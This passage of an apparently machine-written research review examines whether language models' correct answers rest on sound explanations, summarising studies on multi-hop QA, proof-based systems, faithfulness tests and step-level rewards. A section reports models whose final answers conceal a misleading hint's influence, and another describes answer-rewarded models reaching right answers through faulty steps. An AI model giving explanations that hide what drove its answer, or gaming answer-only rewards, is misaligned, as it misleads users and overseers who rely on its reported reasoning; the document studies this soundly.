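With the hint, Qwen3.5-35B produced 13 more correct readings, a gain of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 11 to 37 points), and eight more correct answers. Enlarged sections alone added only one correct reading. The larger model could evidently read the details well enough, and its main problem was finding the right ones.

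The smaller Qwen3.5-4B needed both the hint and the enlarged sections. In the question about sensory and motor results, with only the hint, it chose the correct arm of the study but read the value as about 0 instead of about 0.5. With only the enlarged sections, it chose the wrong arm. With both, it got everything right.

Qwen3.5-4B also produced seven more correct readings with the hint, though it answered 32 questions correctly either way. A score based only on answers would have missed this improvement. However, the hint supplies two of the four facts that a good explanation needs, so the experiment does not show that the models could find those facts themselves.

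### Harder questions have worse explanations

Chu and colleagues' results show how much the questions matter. They called a response reliable if the source text or earlier steps supported every step, the reasoning addressed what the question asked, and it established the model's answer. By the final human verdicts, 2,114 of the 2,598 answers were correct and 1,914 responses were reliable, so at most 90.5% of the correct answers had reliable reasoning.

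That leaves at least 200 correct answers with faulty reasoning. In 28 of them, the reasoning pursued the wrong target or did not establish the answer. The others had at least one unsupported step.

The overall figure combines three sets of questions with very different results. The next table uses GPT-5.6 Sol's grades. Its last column divides the share of reliable responses by the share of correct answers. This gives an upper limit on how many correct answers came in reliable responses, because a reliable response could in principle have a wrong answer.

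| Questions | Model | Correct answers | Reliable responses | Correct answers with reliable reasoning, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 90.6% | 98% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Ministral-3-8B | 84.2% | 80.9% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 94.9% | 91.9% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.0% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | Ministral-3-8B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 87% |
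| MuSiQue | Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 52.5% | 80% |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 32.2% | 58% |
| MuSiQue | Ministral-3-8B | 49.4% | 24.7% | 50% |

Ministral-3-8B gave reliable reasoning for nearly all of its correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but for no more than half on MuSiQue. The share of correct answers with reliable reasoning can therefore be much lower on hard questions than on easy ones, even for the same model.

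These results are probably better than they would be on ordinary test questions. Chu and colleagues first removed every question whose source text did not lead to a single answer matching the reference. They dropped 434 of 1,300 questions, including 345 of the 600 from MuSiQue. The models also always had the evidence they needed instead of having to find it.

Advani found flawed reasoning behind 68% of correct answers on HotpotQA, while Chu and colleagues' results in the table above suggest the figure could be as low as 3% to 13%. Differences in models and question selection may explain part of this gap. The supplied text probably matters too, because without it a model has to recall each fact, and Advani found that correct background text helped most on HotpotQA.

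Training can also improve answers and explanations unevenly. Chu and colleagues trained the three models further on examples of well-supported reasoning. The models' answers became more accurate and their individual steps sounder, but the share of responses whose steps were sound but that missed the question or did not establish the answer rose from 5.4% to between 10.4% and 10.7%. A training method that also taught the models to connect question, reasoning and answer kept this share to 6.2%. With this method, 89.0% of responses were reliable.

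#### Testing each step separately

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to finding weak steps. It introduces 967 four-step questions, each with at least one step that involves arithmetic. In one question, the first two steps are to identify who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw) and his country of citizenship (Ireland). The third is to calculate how many different three-person committees a group of seven can form (35). The last is to name the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

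Gu and colleagues gave the models each step as a separate multiple-choice question that included the correct answers to earlier steps. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |
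| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

If mistakes on the four steps were independent, GPT-5.4 would get all four right on about 66% of the questions:

0.938 × 0.957 × 0.927 × 0.796 = 0.66

The model answered 71% of the whole questions correctly, compared with the 66% this calculation predicts, and the other two models also scored five to seven points higher than predicted. The models may have reached some right answers despite missing a step. Mistakes may also cluster on the same difficult questions, in which case the model got all four steps right on more than 66% of questions.

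These scores measure whether a model can do each step, not whether it explained its answer correctly. A model that can name the author of *Candida* may still leave Shaw out of its explanation or give the wrong country. Even when the models could do all four steps of a question, they answered only about 60% of those questions correctly without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out raised that figure by about 22 points.

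### Multiple-choice and short-answer questions

The format of a question affects how easily a wrong explanation can lead to a right answer. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways …?* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the same 600 problems in short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false form. Half were maths problems from GSM8K and half were deduction puzzles that require three facts. Human graders accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct.

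The paper reports separate averages for answers and reasoning, from which we can calculate a minimum for how often a right answer came with wrong reasoning. When GPT-3.5 had to reject a false answer to a maths problem, 96.7% of its verdicts were right but only 79.3% of its reasoning was. Therefore, at least 17.4% of all its responses, or 18% of those with a right verdict, must have combined a right verdict with wrong reasoning.

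| Model | Task | Right answers | Correct reasoning | Right answers with wrong reasoning, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reject a false answer, maths | 97.3% | 94.0% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | Reject a false answer, deduction | 97.0% | 68.3% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reject a false answer, maths | 96.7% | 79.3% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reject a false answer, deduction | 92.7% | 53.7% | 42% |
| Gemma 7B | Accept a true answer, maths | 98.3% | 57.0% | 42% |
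| GPT-3.5 | Choose "something else", maths | 16.7% | 80.0% | 0% |

A model can easily reject a false answer for the wrong reason. If the correct result is 12 and the proposed answer is 47, a model that calculates 15 will still reject 47. Gemma's high score came instead from accepting nearly every answer offered, true or false. It was right 98.3% of the time when the answer was true and only 10.0% of the time when it was false.

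The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Each question had five options, and the correct one was always "something else" because none of the numbers was right. GPT-3.5 usually worked out the problem correctly but then picked one of the wrong numbers, so its answer score of 16.7% greatly understates how well it reasoned.

Multiple-choice options can also help a model answer correctly despite a small mistake. Song and colleagues saw models make slight calculation errors and then choose the nearest option, which was correct. This may also be why InternVL3.5-38B answered correctly after misreading the protein figure.

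The study can't show that short-answer questions prevent such mismatches, because Song and colleagues treated reasoning accuracy on those questions as identical to answer accuracy. Mismatches can still occur, as the example of 15% of 80 shows. In their results, the question format usually changed the answers more than the reasoning. On the maths problems, reasoning accuracy did not differ significantly between short-answer and multiple-choice questions in 12 of 15 comparisons.

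Gu and colleagues also found that question format had a large effect on scores. GPT-5.4 got 70.8% of their questions right when given four options, but when it had to write its own answers, only 27.1% exactly matched the reference. Part of the drop occurs because exact matching counts correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently. With partial credit for shared words, the score was 43.6.

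### Economics and statistics exams

Akimitsu's economics exam tested 38 models, including the strongest in this group of studies. It has 60 graduate-level problems, each with one correct answer and a worked solution, and the models attempted them several times. When the prompt asked for an explanation, 62.2% of the answers were correct, and the judge considered the reasoning equivalent to the worked solution in 57.9% of the responses.

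Missing explanations may account for the entire 4.3-point difference. About 6.8% of the responses contained no explanation, and Akimitsu counted all of them as incorrect reasoning. GPT-5.5, for example, often returned just a word or a number after several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning. A missing explanation is a failure if the aim is to measure what a user can check, but it isn't evidence that the model reasoned incorrectly.

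The two averages also don't show how many right answers had bad reasoning, because Akimitsu does not report how the marks combined.

Akimitsu also added an irrelevant but plausible passage to every problem. The share of correct answers fell from 62.2% to 49.1%, and the share with correct reasoning fell almost as much, from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share of responses whose answer followed from the stated reasoning hardly changed, going from 85.9% to 84.6%, so a reader who checked only for that would have noticed little difference.

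McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that the subject matter of an explanation does not help much either. They gave 15 models 90 questions from four statistics exams and collected an explanation with every answer. Grok 4.3 answered the most multiple-choice questions correctly (78.1%) and Gemini 2.0 the fewest (54.8%).

McGee and colleagues did not grade the explanations but used a program to sort them by topic, such as hypothesis testing or reading histograms, based on the words in them. The models covered much the same topics although their accuracy differed, and the researchers found no evidence that the topics differed between right and wrong answers. A model that misapplies a confidence interval still writes about confidence intervals, so a grader has to check what the explanation claims about them.

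## Does the answer depend on the explanation?

Correct answers and correct explanations can occur together for three reasons. A good explanation may lead a system to the right answer. The system may choose an answer first and produce an explanation to fit it, so that a right answer leads to a right explanation. Or the question may be easy enough that the system gets both right, without either affecting the other. A correlation between the two is consistent with all three reasons, and so are parallel gains like those of CB-ANLI, whose answers and explanations both improved when it could draw on past cases.

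To separate the three, a researcher has to keep the questions the same, change either the explanation or the answer, and see whether the other changes too.

### Changing the facts a system reads

*Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions* (Valentino, Thayaparan and Freitas, 2020) tests whether better facts lead to better answers. Its method for choosing facts borrows the idea from the philosophy of science that a good explanation unifies things that seemed unrelated, as Newton's law of gravitation does for falling apples and orbiting planets. A fact that explains many similar questions should therefore be a good candidate for explaining a new one.

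The method gives each fact two scores. The relevance score measures how closely the fact's wording matches the question and answer. The unification score is calculated like CB-ANLI's reuse score, so it is high for a fact that helped to explain many similar past questions, here the 100 most similar. The method then combines the two:

total score = 0.83 × relevance + 0.17 × unification

One question asks for an example of a force producing heat, and the answer is two sticks getting warm when rubbed together. The explanation needs the fact that friction causes the temperature of an object to increase, which has almost no words in common with the question or answer. Ranked by relevance alone, this fact came 1,472nd. Adding the unification score moved it up to 21st, because the explanations for similar past questions, such as one about rubbing sandpaper on wood, had used it.

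For each answer option, Valentino and colleagues then gave BERT the question, the option and the top-ranked facts retrieved for that option. BERT estimated how likely the option was to be right. The table shows the percentage of WorldTree test questions it answered correctly.

| Facts per option | Ranked by relevance | Ranked by relevance and unification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
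| 5 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 31.8 | 45.1 |

With three well-chosen facts, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points. The gain was largest on the harder questions, where BERT's accuracy rose from 26.3%, about the level of guessing, to 42.0%. Every row uses the same questions, so the differences can't be due to question difficulty.

Most of the gain came from having any relevant facts. With three facts, unification added only 2.2 points, which could be chance in a test of about 1,240 questions. Unification mattered much more with ten facts. BERT scored ten points lower with ten facts ranked by relevance alone than with no facts, while ten facts from the combined ranking still improved its score.

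This shows that the facts influenced the answers, but not that BERT reasoned from them. Facts retrieved for a wrong option usually match it less well, so BERT may have just picked the option whose facts matched best.

#### More facts, worse answers

In the study that introduced ExplanationLP, Thayaparan and colleagues tested larger numbers of facts. They gave BERT-large, PathNet and their own constraint solver between 20 and 50 facts per option, half of them central and half grounding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the unification method ranked the central facts.

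| Facts per option | BERT-large | PathNet | ExplanationLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| 30 | 27.4 | 40.8 | 56.4 |
| 40 | 24.9 | 41.2 | 54.2 |
| 50 | 26.6 | 42.8 | 54.2 |

BERT-large scored 47.3% with no facts, so adding even 20 facts lowered its score. A longer list is more likely to include the facts needed to answer a question, but it also contains more irrelevant ones. BERT has to read the whole list, whereas PathNet picks out a chain of two facts and ExplanationLP searches for a small connected set. For those two models, extra facts only add candidates.

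Noise is probably not the only reason for BERT-large's collapse. If the model had learned to ignore the facts, it would have stayed near 47%. Instead it fell to about the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that training failed. Thayaparan and colleagues say the smaller BERT-base handled added facts better because it could train on larger batches. BERT can also read only 512 word pieces at a time, and 50 facts may exceed that.

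Recent language models handle irrelevant text far better. In the tests by Tao and colleagues described earlier, removing irrelevant text changed the accuracy of three 2026 models on HotpotQA by only 0.3 points. The older result still matters for evaluation because it shows that a system can answer less accurately when given the right facts than when given none.

### Giving a model the answer

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which four models were given the answer and their reasoning was measured: Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-nano, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If models reason badly because they are unsure of the answer, telling them the answer should improve their reasoning.

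In one test, the models checked 600 worked solutions to maths problems and marked the faulty steps. The errors fell into three broad kinds: redundant steps, invalid steps, and problems such as a missing condition. Giving the models the correct final answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons across models and error types. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose score on redundant steps improved by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

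In the other test, the models wrote their own reasoning for 125 problems from each of four collections, and a program scored it for qualities such as grammar and how closely each step matched the source text. When the models were given the answer, all four scored lower on GSM8K, by 0.003 to 0.010, and higher on CosmosQA, a set of reading questions, by 0.004 to 0.009. However, the program compares the CosmosQA steps with text that includes the correct option, and Ling and colleagues attribute most of the gain to models copying the option they were given.

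Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from how models structure their reasoning rather than from uncertainty about the answer. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Finding mistakes in someone else's solution is a different task from explaining an answer, and the program's scores do not measure whether the reasoning is correct. GSM8K is also so easy for these models that supplying the answer gave them little new information. Ling and colleagues left it out of their later experiments because the two models used there already got nearly every question right.

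A stronger test would supply the answer only on questions a model had got wrong, and have people grade the reasoning before and after. Even then, unchanged quality would not show that the answer had no influence, because a model might change its steps to suit the answer without making them better or worse. The copying on CosmosQA is a mild example of this.

### Calculating the answer from the explanation

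In some systems, the answer depends on the explanation by design. Entailer, for example, builds a proof for every answer option and chooses the option whose proof scores highest.

Entailer starts from a statement, such as "a suit of armor conducts electricity", and uses its language model to estimate the probability that it is true. It then looks for premises that would establish the statement, here that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. If the proof scores higher than the direct estimate, Entailer keeps it and tries to prove each premise in the same way, up to three levels deep. In this example, the model assigned low confidence to the conclusion but high confidence to both premises.

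Making the answer depend on a proof did not reduce accuracy and hardly improved it. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that also require common knowledge, Tafjord and colleagues found that Entailer answered 75.2% correctly with proofs, the same as with the direct estimates alone. On a second set, the figures were 75.4% with proofs and 74.1% without.

Another version of the system chose whichever answer had the most confident score, direct or proved. It chose an answer other than the one with the best proof on 16.8% of the OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of the second set. Even a system built around proofs can therefore give answers that don't depend on them if it has another way to choose.

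Macaw, by contrast, is a question answering system that writes its explanation after the answer. Six people compared explanations from Entailer and Macaw for 100 correct answers, without knowing that they came from different systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's explanations and 34% of Macaw's. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of cases and Macaw's in 23%. The order of answer and explanation may not account for the whole gap, because Entailer also discards proofs that its own model scores as false or invalid, and Macaw has no such check.

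#### A proof can depend on false facts

Nearly 30% of Entailer's explanations for correct answers did not clearly support the conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got right with direct estimates but wrong with proofs. False premises caused 33% of these errors and faulty reasoning caused 47%. The other 20% came from problems with the questions, such as having more than one valid answer.

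In one case, Entailer concluded that desert plants grow closer together. Its premises were that a desert contains little water and that plants grow closer together as water decreases. The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false, since plants that compete for scarce water tend to grow further apart. The explanation accurately shows why the system chose its answer, and a reader can use it to find the mistake, but it does not show why the language model gave the false premise a high score.

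Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, tried to prevent this by requiring every proof to end in facts from a trusted collection. Given a hypothesis, NELLIE first searches for a WorldTree fact that establishes it. If there is none, a language model generates pairs of statements that would together establish it, and other trained models filter out bad pairs. NELLIE then tries to prove any statement in the pair that is not already a fact. A proof's score is that of its weakest step, and NELLIE cannot choose an option it has not proved.

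NELLIE answered 71.4% of the WorldTree questions correctly. Entailer answered 45.2% correctly with a language model the same size as NELLIE's, and 73.2% with one almost four times as large.

OpenBookQA questions often need everyday knowledge that WorldTree lacks, such as what a suit of armour is made of. When Weir and colleagues added a collection of such facts to NELLIE, its accuracy rose by 11 to 12 percentage points, and it proved 9 to 12 points more of the correct statements. The added facts could only help by entering a proof, so this is good evidence that explanations can produce answers.

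#### True facts can support a false conclusion

NELLIE could produce faulty proofs even with trusted facts. It "proved" that planting a tree will have a negative effect on an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Both facts are true, but the second applies only to some activities. It also "proved" that cutting wood with a saw requires light. One step in that proof relied on the fact that seeing requires light, apparently because NELLIE treated "saw" as the past tense of "see".

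Weir and colleagues read 50 proofs of correct answers and found 39 (78%) perfectly acceptable. Most of the others had a gap at one step. Multiplying 78% by the answer accuracy of 71.4% gives a rough joint accuracy of 56%, although the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points because the sample was small. More than a fifth of the 50 proofs were flawed, even though every answer depended on its proof and every proof ended in facts from the collection.

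### Testing reasoning that a model writes

When a language model writes its reasoning in free text, its answer may not depend on that reasoning, and reading the text cannot show whether it does. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) asks graders to judge whether reasoning "appears reverse-engineered from the answer", but a model could work backwards from its answer and still write reasoning that reads naturally. Researchers therefore change what the model reads or writes and check whether its answer changes.

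#### Removing the reasoning

The simplest test is to compare the model's answers with and without written reasoning. Ling and colleagues ran this comparison and found that the effect of removing the reasoning depends on the task.

| Model | Questions | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Olympiad maths (OlympiadBench) | 4.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Olympiad maths (Omni-MATH) | 6.9% | 33.7% |
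| GPT-5.4-nano | Logic puzzles (FLD) | 66.1% | 77.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Olympiad maths (OlympiadBench) | 18.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 62.4% | 61.0% |

On the maths problems, both models needed the written steps to reach most of their right answers. On ProofWriter, where the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of rules, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did no better with reasoning than without. Such reasoning may describe a decision the model would have made anyway.

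*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found something similar when models judged how far to trust a source. The models responded to how a source presented its methods, but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible. For every model, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off, so reasoning did not correct the error.

Comparing answers with and without reasoning shows only whether the reasoning as a whole affects the answer. A model might need to write several steps to solve a problem and still describe one of them wrongly.

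#### Adding a misleading hint

Another test adds something to the question that should not affect the answer, such as a misleading hint. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation has to mention the hint.

Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text, then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both texts for any acknowledgement of a hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the answer. The cases came from 12 reasoning models with public weights.

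| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

(The 32.3% is what remains after subtracting the other three figures.)

The final answer showed no sign of the hint in 67% of the cases where the hint influenced it. Reading the thinking text reduces that to about 12%, so the thinking text is a much better guide to what affected the answer than the explanation users normally see. Rates varied widely by model and type of hint, and for some combinations the answer left out the hint more than 90% of the time.

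These percentages apply only to answers that a hint had influenced, so they do not measure how often explanations of ordinary answers are unfaithful. Mentioning the hint also does not make an explanation faithful, because a model could still misstate how much the hint affected its answer.

#### Removing a premise

Removing a necessary piece of information can also make a question impossible to answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions altered this way. Most of the models wrote early in their reasoning that the question might have no solution. Yet they declined to answer only a small proportion of these questions, and often repeatedly rechecked the wording and definitions instead. Their reasoning contained the right conclusion, but the final response usually did not follow from it.

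### When the edit gives the game away

Any test that alters evidence has to account for the effects of the alteration itself. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for judging whether a set of passages contains all the evidence needed to answer a question. These benchmarks need incomplete sets, which their makers often create by changing a name.

The earlier question about where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters draws on two passages. According to one, he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and according to the other, the company is based in Mumbai. If an editor changes the company's name in the second passage only, the two no longer connect. But the new name is out of place in otherwise familiar text, and a program may detect that without comparing the passages.

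Han and colleagues showed that this is a serious problem. They tested a program that used a language model to score how probable each passage's wording was, one passage at a time, so it could not have followed a chain between passages. On 2,214 pairs of complete and broken sets made from HotpotQA, it gave the complete set the better score 99.7% of the time. The 11 systems under evaluation ranged from 73.2% to 99.8%.

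Their remedy is a control in which the editor changes the name in *both* passages, leaving the chain intact but the text edited. This gives two measures:

chain effect = share of pairs where the edited but intact set beats the broken one − 0.5

edit effect = share of pairs where the original set beats the edited but intact one − 0.5

A system that responds only to broken chains would have a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of 0. The table shows four systems on a separate set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs. The probe is a small classifier trained on one layer of Qwen3.8-27B, and the other three are language models that judged whether the evidence was sufficient.

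| System | Original beats broken | Chain effect | Edit effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.5% | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.9% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.9% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The probe ranks first on the ordinary score and Gemma ranks last, but ranking the systems by the difference between the two effects exactly reverses the order. Someone who chose a system by its ordinary score would have picked the probe, which the editing affected most.

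The control has a weakness, because the intact set has two edited passages and the broken set has only one. When Han and colleagues edited two passages in both, the probe's difference rose from −0.24 to −0.02, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 0.02 to 0.17. Qwen3.8-27B also responded clearly more to broken chains than to edits on a small set from MuSiQue, but not on the larger HotpotQA set.

Another test used every edited passage equally often in intact and broken sets, so no program could succeed by scoring passages separately. All 11 systems still preferred the intact sets. However, a program that only checked whether a name in one passage matched the title of the other got a perfect score. The test therefore shows that the systems detect mismatched names, but it doesn't establish that they reason from one fact to the next.

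These systems judged evidence rather than answering questions, so ChainCheck doesn't overturn the removal tests described earlier. But the same doubt applies whenever changing the evidence changes the answer. The model may have lost a fact it needed, or it may have reacted to text that no longer looked natural. An edit that leaves the reasoning intact helps show which happened.

### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

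Researchers can also test this link through training. If a right answer required right steps, rewarding a model for right answers alone would also correct its steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding right answers with rewarding right steps on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model.

People checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems for each trained model. In some versions, a second model, the reward model, scored 96 attempts at each problem to help choose the best one. One kind of reward model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the other learned from human judgements of whether the steps so far were right. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

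| Training and choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Imitated human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Rewarded for right answers, answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| Imitated human solutions, answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
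| Imitated human solutions, step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 83% |
| Imitated human solutions, then trained and chosen with an answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 84% |

The wrong-answer rates in the first two rows differ by about one point, but the model rewarded only for answers reached its right answers through faulty steps far more often. That reward accepts any solution that ends in the right number, including one whose mistakes cancel out.

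The human checkers often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. In the first row, both checkers found a faulty step in 7.9% of the right answers, and at least one did in 31.7%. In the second row, the figures are 4.8% and 18.0%, so imitating human solutions led to a lower rate of faulty steps by either count.

Reward models that learned only from final answers reduced faulty steps almost as much as those that learned from human judgements of steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the answer-trained models' predictions agreed more closely with the human judgements than with the answer labels they had learned from. Checking for sound steps may be the easiest way to predict whether an unfinished solution will reach the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be particular to GSM8K, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong final number.

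Diff-Comb Explainer calculates its answer from the facts it selects, so it learned to choose better facts even when trained on answers alone. A language model can reach the right answer without using its explanation, so rewarding correct answers does less to improve the explanation.

Rewarding or imitating good steps does not ensure that those steps address the question or support the answer. In the more recent work by Chu and colleagues, training on well-supported reasoning made individual steps sounder, but more responses had sound steps that missed the question or failed to establish the answer. This did not happen when the training also taught the models to connect the steps to the question and the answer.
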